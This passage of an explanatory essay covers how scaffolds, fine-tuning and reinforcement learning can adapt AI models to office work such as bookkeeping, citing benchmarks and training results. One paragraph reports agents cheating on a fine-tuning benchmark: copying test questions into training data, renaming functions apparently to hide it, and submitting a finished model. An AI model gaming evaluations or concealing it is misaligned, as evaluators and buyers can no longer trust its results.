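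Comparisons between scaffolds can easily mislead, though. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a software test in one harness and 55.4% in another. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, object that most such figures come from single runs, and that repeated runs of the same setup can differ by up to 6 points. They also cite a study in which the same harness scored 19.1% with a minimal link to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one.

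They therefore ran seven models in three widely used harnesses and repeated the runs. On the 45 hardest repair tasks, switching harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same share as rerunning one harness, while switching model changed 26%. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 tasks in Claude Code, 37 in a command-line-only harness, and 38 in OpenCode. The harness made a larger difference for two other models. OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind with one, apparently because it didn't continue replies that had hit a length limit, and 14 points ahead of the command-line harness with the other. With a third model, the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest without a detectable gain.

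All three harnesses let the model run commands and see the results, so Liu and Han measured the value of refining a scaffold, not of having one. Taken with the other results, their study suggests that elaborate routines for reasoning and planning are the parts most likely to become redundant on familiar tasks. But a more capable model would still need software to give it information such as this month's ledger or the owner's remark about the van.

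Whenever a firm changes models, it can find out which parts of a scaffold it still needs by removing them one at a time and rerunning the unchanged setup for comparison. This test requires a fair number of tasks. Liu and Han estimate that a test with 45 tasks detects a 13-point difference only about half the time, while one with 445 tasks detects a 5-point difference four times out of five.

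## What fine-tuning on domain examples can add

When a scaffold can't correct a weakness, a vendor can try fine-tuning the model on worked examples. Running the training can be cheap. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents ten hours on one graphics processor to fine-tune a small open model, at a rental cost of up to about $30. Preparing the data can take much more effort. Andrew Ng, in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, describes a laborious process in which researchers find or generate text on a niche subject, clean it, remove duplicates and paraphrase it.

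### From past entries to a trained model

An accounting vendor that trains a model on past bills and the bookkeepers' entries for them would test it on the latest months, after keeping those months out of the training data. A random split would make the test too easy, because suppliers send nearly the same bill every month and the model would have trained on near-copies of the test bills.

Training then minimises the same kind of penalty as in text prediction, which Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, write as

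L = −E[log π(y | x)]

Here x is a bill, y is the bookkeeper's entry, π(y | x) is the probability the model gives that entry, and E is the average over the examples. The formula rewards the model for making the bookkeeper's exact entry more likely, including any mistakes, but not for making an equally correct entry in other words more likely.

The vendor can adjust all the model's weights, or freeze them and train a small added set. The most common way to train an added set is LoRA, which adds the product of two thin matrices to a matrix of the model's weights. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, or 16.8 million, the thin matrices could be 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096. Together they would hold 131,072 weights, less than 1% as many.

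After fine-tuning, the vendor has to test the model on the bills it held back from training and on everything else the model could do before, because training on new material can overwrite old abilities.

In one experiment logged by Rank and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 had to train Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, to write short Python functions. Opus found public programming examples and wrote a filter to remove any that overlapped with the test. The first training run, on 203,178 examples, was still unfinished after almost six hours, so Opus cut the data to 20,000 examples and later raised it to 30,000. Gemma went from solving none of a small sample of problems to solving 37.3% of 150. The job took 9 hours 20 minutes and $4.62 in model fees. The score covers only the target skill, so it doesn't show whether Gemma got worse at anything else.

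### Format is easy to change

Before post-training, models often fail tests because they answer in the wrong form. Qwen3-1.7B scored 8.5% on a multiple-choice science test on which random guessing would score 25%. Rank and colleagues therefore also tested the untrained models with a few worked examples in the prompt, which gives a rough idea of what they could already do. In November, *TrainExplorer* (2026) reported results from newer agents on the same tests. The table gives average scores for four small models, with the best agent for each test:

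| Test | Untrained | Untrained, with examples in the prompt | Fine-tuned by the best agent | Developers' own version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 1.5% | 1.7% | 96.8% | 85.0% |
| School maths | 20.4% | 45.0% | 78.5% | 87.0% |
| Short programs | 12.8% | 31.5% | 64.0% | 71.5% |
| Science questions | 8.5% | 22.6% | 31.8% | 36.2% |
| Health advice | 9.5% | 19.1% | 31.8% | 43.3% |
| Creative writing | 1.3% | 7.2% | 36.7% | 70.2% |
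| Competition maths | 1.7% | 5.1% | 11.7% | 29.2% |

Function calling means writing a request to software with exactly the right syntax and values. Examples in the prompt barely helped, while fine-tuning almost solved the problem. Part of the difference may come from the test set-up, because the prompted models ran without the usual chat formatting. Still, this is the kind of task best suited to fine-tuning, and firms have similar ones, such as producing entries in the rigid import format of an old accounting package. In *SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens*, nrehiew also recommends fine-tuning for drastic changes in output format, but warns that it affects the rest of the model too.

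Good style is harder to teach than correct format. On creative writing, the best agent's models scored about half as high as the developers' versions. Ng also observes that models trained on the whole public web still struggle with some styles that many editors could manage.

### Procedures the model half knows

The results for procedures are mixed. Fine-tuning raised the small models' scores well above their prompted scores on school maths, but added less than seven points on competition maths. We would expect this pattern if training mostly brought out reasoning that the models already had. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* supports this explanation with evidence from a model's internals that fine-tuning reused the base model's existing reasoning abilities and suppressed some of its other features.

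The developers' versions did much better on competition maths, so models of this size can score higher than 11.7%. Rank and colleagues think agents would probably need reinforcement learning, examples from stronger models or new methods to catch up. The agents they watched nearly always relied on fine-tuning and spent their time adjusting the data and settings.

A model can also score well even if its skill is narrow, as GPT-3 did when it learned to multiply only numbers of familiar sizes. An accounting vendor's test should therefore include bills from new suppliers and unusually long bills.

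### Facts are slow to learn and can do damage

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, studied what happens when the examples contain facts new to the model. They asked PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, simple questions such as who founded an organisation. They repeated each question many times and classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. Then they fine-tuned copies of the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested the copies on questions about other facts.

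The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. As it did learn them, it got more of the other questions wrong. A simple formula fits the results well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

where k and u are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned, each as a share of the whole training set. Suppose half the examples are unknown facts. When the model has learned all the known ones and a tenth of the unknown ones, the formula gives an accuracy of 40.1%. When it has learned everything, accuracy is down to 36.4%.

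The damage was worst when every example was an unknown fact. After a short training run, the model still correctly answered 96% of the questions it had reliably got right before, but after 50 passes through the data it correctly answered only 56%.

Gekhman and colleagues could prevent most of this by stopping early or by removing the unknown facts from the data. But the model then doesn't learn those facts, so neither remedy is much help to a vendor that wants to add them. Later methods also protect old knowledge without making it much safer to add new knowledge. *Gradual Learning* (2024) describes research in which training on facts that the model probably knew already improved accuracy and preserved earlier knowledge. According to *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), many other studies try to get models to draw on what they learned in pretraining.

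The 2025 paper also reports a likely mechanism. After a model learns a new fact, it becomes much more likely to give the same answer in unrelated contexts. A bookkeeping model that had learned which garage services the van might start putting that garage's name on other garages' bills.

Fine-tuning can still add facts. PaLM 2 eventually learned every fact in its training set, and Ng describes labs adding niche knowledge with large amounts of carefully prepared text. A small firm won't prepare that much text about its client list.

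### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Fine-tuning can also damage other abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues trained copies of a small Qwen model on maths, chemistry or tool use, some by fine-tuning and others by reinforcement learning, then tested them all on unrelated skills. They tried dozens of settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved. Among models that did equally well on the new task, those trained by reinforcement learning kept much more of their old ability. In maths, even a small gain from fine-tuning came with a sharp loss on the unrelated skills.

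They found that forgetting depends on how far training moves the model from its original behaviour on the new task. They measure this with the KL divergence,

distance = E[log(π₀(y | x) / π(y | x))]

where π₀ is the original model, π is the trained one, and the average is over outputs y that the original model would produce. Suppose the original model labels a fuel bill "van fuel" 90% of the time and "vehicle fuel" 10% of the time, and either is fine. If the bookkeeper's examples reverse those percentages, the distance is 0.8 × ln 9, or about 1.76, although the entries are no better than before. Reinforcement learning with a scorer that accepts both labels has no reason to move the model at all.

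This distance accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in the language models. In the image experiment, fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when Shenfeld and colleagues chose the correct labels closest to the original model's behaviour, so fine-tuning isn't inherently worse. This suggests that a vendor should let the model draft the entries, have bookkeepers correct only what is wrong, and train on the corrected drafts.

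Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* that fine-tuning with a smaller learning rate greatly reduced the loss of general ability, while the gains in the target domain stayed about the same. They add that a smaller learning rate doesn't always prevent the loss completely.

### Copying a stronger model

A vendor could have a stronger model write the examples instead of paying bookkeepers, but training on another model's answers can damage unrelated skills. A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *why does off model sft degrade capabilities*, reports how several models did on unrelated tasks after being trained on other models' answers to ordinary chat questions. They mostly kept their general knowledge and ability to follow instructions, but some became much worse at maths. This happened to Qwen models even when the answers came from Claude Opus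 4.7 or GPT-5.5, so imitation of a weak teacher can't be the whole explanation.

The researchers tentatively blame the new examples for pushing a model from the style of reasoning it has practised into another model's unfamiliar style. The damage appeared mainly on problems that need long reasoning, and it was smaller when the researchers trained only the model's answers and not its private reasoning. A little further training on the model's own earlier chat answers usually restored most of its ability, which would hardly have worked if the maths had been erased. But one large Llama model remained partly impaired when they had changed all its weights.

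The repair takes few enough resources for the vendor to try it routinely, but the vendor has to test unrelated skills to notice the damage. A model that enters bills perfectly could have become worse at tracing a $270 difference.

### Specialised models against general ones

Rank and colleagues report some cases in which a narrowly trained model beat a general one. The agent GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's general-purpose version. Another small model, SmolLM3-3B, reached 91%, compared with 84% for the official version, even though its developer had trained that version to use tools. They also include a science test on which Gemma scored 33% compared with 31%, but the test has 448 questions, so a difference that small could easily be chance.

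These were the best of many runs. Codex Max averaged only 30.8% on function calling across the four small models, partly because runs that broke the rules received the untrained model's score. Newer agents do better, and *TrainExplorer* reports that four of them beat the official versions on average.

In all these results, the specialised models beat general versions of the same small models on one simple kind of task. They show that narrow training can beat broad training when the underlying model is the same. A vendor's claim to beat the leading general models at real accounting work is much stronger, and the vendor's own benchmark isn't enough to establish it. The firm can test the claim by giving both models the same unseen bills, and giving the general model the house rules and some worked entries as well. Otherwise the specialised model may win only because it has learned the firm's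 conventions, such as which account the van's fuel goes to.

A specialised model can also lose its lead over general models. The training that taught GPT-3 to multiply has little practical value now that a general model can write a short script to do it. Although arithmetic is not office work, an accounting model faces the same risk. Its general ability stays roughly at the level of the model it started from, so the vendor has to repeat the training whenever a much better model appears. The vendor can reuse the examples and the test, which makes them a better investment than the trained weights.

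### Agents that do the fine-tuning

If agents could do this training well, fine-tuning models for one task after another would become much cheaper. *PostTrainBench* measures how close they are. Each agent trains four small models for seven tests, one test at a time, with no starter code or data. The combined score gives more weight to tests on which the model developers' own post-training adds less.

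In March 2026, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 23.2%. The untrained models scored 7.5%, or 18.1% with examples in the prompt, so ten hours of training by the best agent helped only slightly more than adding examples did. The developers' versions scored 51.1%, even though they have to be good at many tasks and the agents could focus on one test. Agents have improved quickly, however. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, scored 9.9%, and by November 2026 *TrainExplorer* reported 36.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

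*TrainExplorer*'s system scored 39.0%. It chooses methods from a library of over 300 papers and changes one part of the training at a time to isolate the effect of each change. Its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is small, given that scores from repeated runs in the March tests often varied by two points or more. Its 7.3-point lead over Claude Code with the same model is better evidence that the approach works.

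Some agents cheated. The language model that Rank and colleagues used to check for cheating flagged 23 violations in the later round of tests. Opus 4.6, the best performer, accounted for 12 of them in 84 runs. It copied test questions into its training data and in one case changed the function names, apparently to hide the copying. Another agent gave up on training and submitted the developer's finished model. A firm that buys a fine-tuned model should therefore keep its test bills where neither the vendor nor its agents can access them.

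### Choosing between a prompt, retrieval and fine-tuning

A reasonable approach is to put short rules and a few worked examples in the prompt, retrieve facts that are numerous or likely to change, and fine-tune only if the model still gets a stable, recurring task wrong when the prompt includes good examples. Prompting comes first because a prompt takes minutes to change and, in *PostTrainBench*, examples alone more than doubled the untrained models' score. The function-calling results are the best argument for fine-tuning when examples don't help.

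The case for retrieving facts is less direct, since Gekhman and colleagues didn't compare fine-tuning with retrieval. They did show that models learn new facts slowly through fine-tuning, and that learning them can damage existing knowledge. Retrieval doesn't change the model's weights, though it can fail to find the right record.

Cost can also justify fine-tuning, even when a long prompt works. Twenty worked entries of 500 tokens each add 10,000 tokens to the prompt for every bill, or 3 million tokens a month for a firm that processes 300 bills. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, the firm would pay only $3 a month, so it should keep the prompt. A vendor with 5,000 such clients would pay $15,000 a month, so it has good reason to train the common format and procedure into the weights. It should still keep each client's facts, such as the private half of the van lease, in a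 note that someone can correct.

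## What reinforcement learning on purpose-built tasks can add

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs only a way to check answers, so nobody has to write out the correct ones, as they do for fine-tuning. If a model is being trained to find the mistake that caused a $270 difference in a company's March accounts, the scorer checks only whether the model named the mistaken entry, not how it found it. Training therefore also reinforces any trick that passes the check.

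### One training step

Suppose the training program gives the model the same March books eight times, and two of the attempts find the mistaken entry. Those two score 1 and the other six score 0, so the group's average is 0.25. A widely used method called GRPO turns each score into an "advantage", which Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, write essentially as

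advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

The standard deviation is 0.43, so each success gets +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. The program then shifts the weights to make successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely, in proportion to these numbers. Every token in an attempt gets the same credit, so training also discourages a sensible first step if the attempt later fails.

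A toy model with a single weight, z, shows the effect. With probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)), it lists the unmatched amounts and finds the mistake. Otherwise it guesses and fails. When z is −1.10, the model succeeds 25% of the time. Averaging the pushes from the eight attempts and taking a step of size 1 raises z to −0.67 and the success rate to 34%. A real model has billions of weights and takes much smaller steps.

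If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the weights don't change. The same happens if all eight succeed. A model that never solves a task learns nothing from it, and one that solves it 1% of the time will fail all eight attempts 92% of the time, so most of its training on that task has no effect.

### Base models that catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the Tsinghua study that Patel cited to Douglas, suggests that reinforcement learning can only make existing abilities dependable, not create new ones. The study tested models on maths, programming and visual reasoning before and after this training. The trained models did better when each model had one attempt per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the "base" models, which hadn't had this training,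 overtook them. On one set of maths problems, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

For example, suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 5% of the time. Its pass@1 is 5% and its pass@128 is 99.9%. Training then raises its success rate to 90% on seven of the problems and lowers it to zero on the other three. This raises its pass@1 to 63% but lowers its pass@128 to 70%.

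The base models could reach their late successes through sound reasoning, not only through lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest questions in a school maths test, and found at least one sound solution from the base model for 24 of the 25 it had solved. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's answers, though they checked this on only two problems. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, enabled a model to solve more problems. Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to current methods and thought that better exploration or practice in interactive environments might change it.

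Even on this view, reinforcement learning is useful to the small firm, which can't pick the best of 128 sets of accounts and so needs the improvement from 5% to 63%. A task that the base model never gets right is a harder case.

### From no successes to almost all

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a purpose-built task. They adapted Manufactoria, an old computer game in which players build machines that sort robots by the colours on a tape. They wrote new puzzles and invented a programming notation for the solutions, so no model could have seen either before. In one family of puzzles, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters solved none, even with 128 attempts at each puzzle (a pass@128 of zero).

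Ordinary training, with all-or-nothing scoring, made no progress, as the formula implies. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test case a program passed. Progress soon stalled again, with almost no fully correct programs, but the model had improved enough for them to switch back to all-or-nothing scoring. For about 450 more steps, less than 1% of the programs were fully correct. Then the success rate rose sharply, and the final model solved the whole family. A team that had stopped at step 400 would probably have reported that reinforcement learning couldn't teach this task.

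*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why pass@k so often falls at high k. A model that solves a problem one time in eight already has a pass@256 of practically 100%, so more training on that problem can't raise the figure, but it can narrow the range of solutions the model tries. Most ordinary training goes to problems like this. Chen and colleagues found that during training the model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but lost the ability to solve a larger number. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the data, average pass@1 on two harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

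They then trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts. Their scoring rule gave −1 for every wrong answer, even when all eight were wrong, so training could at least push the model away from those answers. This raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests. They used one model with 7 billion weights and one set of training problems, so larger models may behave differently.

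Before starting reinforcement learning, Cai and colleagues fine-tuned the model on a teacher model's solutions to 20 problems at the edge of its ability. The model had needed a little over 32 attempts to solve ten of them and had narrowly failed to solve the other ten in 256. They did this three times with each of five small models. The base models had failed on 538 problems in total, counting each model's failures separately. After training, the models could solve 226 of these, but could no longer solve 38 that they had solved before. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas plain reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The gain can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone, because the models also learned from the teacher's solutions.

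Plain reinforcement learning causes a small loss on average, but its effect also varies widely. On problems from a 2025 maths competition, it raised one Qwen model's pass@256 from 12.2% to 36.7%. On another maths test, it lowered a Llama model's from 73.6% to 55.4%. The pattern Yue and colleagues found is therefore common but not universal.

### Combining skills

A model might also gain an ability by combining skills it already has. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) first taught a model to work out what each of a set of simple operations does to a string of text. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on problems that applied one operation after another. The model learned to handle combinations it hadn't practised, including longer chains. Training it to predict the text of solutions from the same data didn't have this effect. Reinforcement learning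 on single operations didn't either, according to Yuan and colleagues' post about the work, so the practice had to involve combining them.

*Composition-RL* (2026) reports similar results for ordinary maths. It joins pairs of existing problems so that solving the second requires the answer to the first. Training on these pairs instead of the original problems raised accuracy on three-part problems from 40% to 69% for a small model, and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion weights.

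Reinforcement learning still requires the model to have some initial ability at the task. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), reinforcement learning alone left accuracy below 3% on chains of four text operations. When supervised training on examples that combined operations came first, it brought accuracy to between 40% and 48%, depending on the operations, and reinforcement learning then raised it to between 50% and 61%. Most of the gain here came from the supervised training. This seems to conflict with Yuan and colleagues' finding that supervised training doesn't teach a model to combine skills, though the two experiments used different training procedures.

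### What decides the outcome

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a new ability. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will fail 256 attempts in a row 77% of the time, so a pass@256 of zero doesn't prove that the model lacked the ability. Sun and colleagues have a stronger case than most because their model failed on every problem in the family.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) gives an explanation that reconciles many of these results, based on how errors compound over a chain of steps. Suppose a task has ten steps and the model gets each right 30% of the time. It will complete the whole task about six times in a million attempts. If practice on easier problems raises its accuracy to 90% per step, it will complete the task 35% of the time. The model has learned no new steps, but it can now sometimes finish a task that it almost never finished before.

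This works only if the model knows a suitable method. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) trained a small Qwen model on arithmetic in a made-up number system. Some problems were like calculating a closing balance from an opening one, and others were like calculating the opening balance from the closing one. One group of copies of the model learned from solutions that always reasoned forwards, a second from solutions that reasoned backwards, and a third from a random mixture. All three groups got about 80% right before reinforcement learning.

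The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the copies on longer problems. Accuracy levelled off at about 60% for the forward group and 50% for the backward group, but reached at least 95% for the mixed group, which had learned when to use each method. Neither of the other groups discovered the method it was missing. The model had only 1.5 billion weights, so this doesn't rule out that a larger one could.

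*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning built 13 features inside a model from scratch, because they had no measurable link to reasoning early in training but a clear one by the end. That conclusion seems too strong, since training might instead have strengthened something that was already there but too rare to detect.

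The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the current consensus that the effect of training depends on how close the base model is to solving the task. If the model already succeeds at a task, training mostly makes it succeed more often. New behaviour is more likely on tasks that are slightly too hard for it. The experiments above suggest that the model must also know the basic steps, the scoring must give credit for some progress, and the training must last long enough.

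An accounting vendor can check the first of these cheaply by having the base model attempt each practice task a few hundred times before training. If the model sometimes succeeds, reinforcement learning can probably make it succeed more reliably. If it never succeeds, the vendor can break the task up, add worked examples, or give partial credit for each item on a rubric like those in APEX-Accounting.

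### Repeatable as well as checkable

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, from June 2026, Patel argues that a task must be "grindable" as well as scorable, meaning that many copies of a model can attempt it in parallel from the same starting point in a simulator that behaves the same way each time. This matters because the training step compares each attempt's score with the average. With only one attempt, its score equals the average, so the advantage is zero. If the attempts start from different situations, some will score higher just because they had an easier one.

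The kinds of work that Patel discusses differ a lot in this respect, and bookkeeping falls somewhere in the middle:

| Work | Source of the score | Can many copies start from the same point? | Wait for the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Automatic tests | Yes, each with its own copy of the program | Usually minutes |
| Using websites and office software | Whether the order or booking went through | Only in a replica, because real sites block bots | Usually minutes |
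| Closing the monthly books | Comparison with the correct books | Yes for a fictional company, no for the firm's real March | Minutes in a simulation, up to a year in reality |
| Litigation | The verdict | No | Months or years |
| Running a business | Profit | No | Months or years |

Suppose a new way of arguing a case raises the chance of winning from 50% to 55%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual significance level, a law firm would need about 1,600 cases argued the new way and another 1,600 argued the old way. Few law firms handle that many comparable trials in decades, but a coding model can make 3,200 attempts in a day.

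Patel's main evidence was that models had improved more slowly at using computers than at coding, even though a program can easily check both. He acknowledged other causes, such as the shortage of good image and video data in pretraining. GPT-6 Astra's score on *OSWorld 2.0* suggests that the evidence has also weakened since June. But his explanation of why repetition matters doesn't depend on this example.

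A single occupation can include both tasks that suit this kind of training and tasks that don't. In law, for example, a trial can't be rerun, but a model can draft the same contract or motion a thousand times, and another model can grade the drafts against a rubric that lawyers have written. The model would learn to write what experienced lawyers approve of, which is valuable even if it isn't quite the same as learning what wins cases.

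### Models that build the simulators

One reply to Patel is that models will soon build the practice environments themselves, and he accepts this for software. He expects rapid progress on computer use once models can make faithful copies of applications such as Gmail and Slack, and he notes that building the copies is itself good coding practice.

Much of the work of building coding tasks is already automated. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Dylan Patel, 2026) describes a system that starts with 450,000 past changes to public software projects. A language model works out how to install each project, and the system keeps a change only if at least one test fails before it and all the relevant tests pass afterwards. This leaves 21,336 tasks, about 5% of the original changes. Another system creates more tasks by planting bugs in working code. Kourabi and Patel expect that the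 leading labs do something similar.

A reader commenting on Patel's essay *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* extends the idea to a large group of AI agents that notice which skills they lack, build training environments for them, and train on them. Such a group might need a thousand times as much data as a person to learn a job, but could still learn it sooner because tens of thousands of copies would be collecting the data. The reader makes an exception for skills such as winning a war, because the copies can't each gather data from a different war.

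That exception covers a good deal of ordinary business. A simulator has to reproduce whatever decides the outcome. An application runs on code, so a model can compare its copy with the original. But the outcome of the owner's decision about a second van depends on how her customers will behave. If a model generates that behaviour, training will teach the agent to succeed with simulated customers, and no one can check them against real sales until those sales happen. Simulated customers may still be useful for practising routine work such as chasing late payments, as long as someone compares the results with real ones.

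### Whether practice carries over to other work

None of this would matter much if practice in some domains made models good at the rest. Developers once trained a separate program for each language task, such as translating or summarising, until models trained on general text could do many of them without special training. Douglas expects reinforcement learning to generalise in the same way once it covers enough tasks. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel says the labs similarly hope that practice on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of environments will teach models general problem-solving, such as how to make progress for weeks despite errors and ambiguity.

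Patel argues against this in the December essay. He says there is no point in teaching models to use Excel beforehand if they will soon learn on the job as people do, and that if they won't, AI that can do nearly all knowledge work isn't close. Since the labs are paying for this teaching, he infers that they expect models to keep generalising poorly.

This is weaker evidence of what the labs expect than Patel suggests. A lab might buy an Excel environment just to sell a better Excel assistant this year. Teaching a common skill once may also be more efficient than having the model learn it again for every customer, as Patel accepts for tools like browsers. And if Douglas is right, buying a wide range of environments is how a lab would get a general model.

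Patel has a better argument in the same essay, which doesn't depend on what the labs believe. A biologist told him that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel argues that the biologist's lab prepares its slides in its own way and has many other small tasks like this, so building a training process for each would cost more than it saved. People are valuable because they can learn such tasks from a little feedback.

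Experiments on transfer give some support to both men. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that practised separate maths skills did well on each, often with over 69% accuracy, but almost always failed on problems that combined two of them. Their accuracy also stayed near zero in most tests that needed a new strategy. Sun and colleagues got better results with programs that simulate bouncing balls. Their trained models could handle harder versions and new combinations of familiar features, although they did worse as complexity rose. They mostly failed when a problem needed a different kind of idea, such as recognising a special starting position that makes the ball's path repeat.

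In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models on a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. After training, the models could handle more numbers than before and solutions with unfamiliar structures, but they still had difficulty with some lopsided structures. Yuan and colleagues found that skill at combining operations carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's basic operations.

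These results suggest that a model doesn't need separate training for every task, but they also show that transfer depends on what the model practises. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practising combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but that practising the skills separately may not be enough for combined tasks. The accounting vendor should therefore have its model practise whole monthly closes as well as separate accruals and reconciliations.

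These experiments don't test Douglas's larger claim. They used a few types of puzzle, maths or coding problem, often with small models, while his claim covers a very wide range of work. The commercial evidence is encouraging but hard to interpret. Kourabi and Patel say that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so all the progress over 18 months came from later training. By January 2026, graders rated GPT-5.2's work as good as or better than an expert's on about 71% of the tasks in GDPval, OpenAI's test covering 44 occupations. But the labs had been buying practice tasks in many of the same fields, so a high score doesn't show that skill spread to fields they had left out. A lab could check this by leaving all the environments for a few occupations out of training, then testing the trained model on those occupations.

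### What environments cost and who builds them

Kourabi and Patel estimated in January 2026 that a replica of a website often cost about $20,000, and said that OpenAI had bought hundreds. At that price, 300 would cost $6 million. A lab pays for each replica once and can reuse it to train later models. More than 35 companies had begun selling training environments, most of them with fewer than 20 employees and one to three main customers. Some hire developers overseas to copy the pages of shopping or delivery sites. Others build replicas of programs such as Slack, Gmail and Salesforce, which labs can combine into longer tasks. In such a task, a simulated colleague might message the model halfway through a coding job to ask for an extra feature.

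The replica gives the model a place to practise, but experts in the field usually have to design the tasks, write solutions and decide how to score them. Labs hire doctors, lawyers and finance professionals to do this work through companies such as Surge, Handshake and Mercor, typically for at least three months. Kourabi and Patel believed that Surge alone had annual revenue of close to $1 billion. Some companies were trying to have models write the scoring rubrics, but people still wrote most of them.

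The labs get their environments in different ways. According to Kourabi and Patel, Anthropic worked with more than a dozen suppliers, apparently so that competition would lower prices. OpenAI used fewer suppliers but spent more on data overall, and was building its own team of experts. Google already owned programs such as Docs and Sheets, so it didn't need to copy them. Coding environments were in such demand that Kourabi and Patel thought buyers were acquiring failed start-ups for their private code. These analysts' estimates are partly based on inference, and prices may have changed since.

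The cost matters less when many customers share it. If an accounting vendor with 5,000 clients paid $20,000 for a replica of a common bookkeeping program, the cost would be $4 per client, plus a share of the experts' time. The biologist's lab would have to pay the full cost of an environment for its own slides, and pay again if it changed how it prepared them.

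## Whether the workarounds add up to all economically important work

A shared bookkeeping environment is worth building at $4 per client. But Douglas and Bricken made the much broader claim that, given enough data, existing algorithms could automate white-collar work as a whole. That claim is easy to confuse with weaker or stronger ones.

Suppose the bookkeeper's job consists of 20 tasks and a model can do 16 of them. That is 80% of her tasks, but if the other four take half her time, the 16 account for only half her wages. A model that could do all 20 would have automated a remote job, since she could do the whole job from home. It still couldn't drive the van, so the firm would be far from automating all its work.

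Douglas told Patel that a "drop-in white collar worker" was very likely within two years and close to certain within five. Such a worker would have to do nearly everything the bookkeeper does, including things nobody thought to write down. Bricken described people teaching a model one task at a time, which better fits the weaker claim that AI could do most of the work that office wages now pay for.

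### What has to be true

For today's methods to cover all white-collar work, five things would have to be true. Someone must be able to list the tasks in each job. Developers must be able to get data or a practice environment for each task. Training must make the model reliable at those tasks. The savings must exceed the cost, and the tasks must stay the same long enough for the savings to build up.

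Ege Erdil doubts that a list can capture a job. He co-founded Mechanize, a company that builds practice environments with the aim of automating all work; Douglas and Patel have both invested in it. In a 2025 interview with Patel, Erdil said that people tend to think a job consists of one named activity, when that activity takes up only a small part of the worker's time. For example, a program that booked flights perfectly would leave most of a travel agent's job undone.

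In *You Better Mechanize*, Zvi replied by having OpenAI's o3 split the travel agent's job into six parts, including searching for options, finding out what the client wants, handling payments and dealing with disruptions. He thought AI could already do several of these or would soon be able to, and that the hardest part to automate was negotiating with people who might refuse to deal with an AI. He also argued that a model's abilities at different parts of a job are highly correlated, so a model that can do some parts should soon be able to do the rest.

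A list of a job's parts this coarse is easy to write but isn't enough to train on. "Dealing with disruptions" covers thousands of situations, and somebody has to think of them before building environments for them. If Zvi is right about the correlation, an incomplete list matters much less, because practice on the listed parts will improve the others too. Tests of varied paid work give some idea of how uneven models' abilities are.

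### Freelance projects and office tasks

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, 2025) introduced a test of real freelance projects. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it has 240 projects from 23 fields, which took professionals over 6,000 hours in total. One asks for a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and another for a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company. Experienced Upwork freelancers supplied the original briefs, the input files and the work they had delivered. The test includes only projects whose results a judge can assess by looking or listening, so it leans heavily towards design, video and audio.

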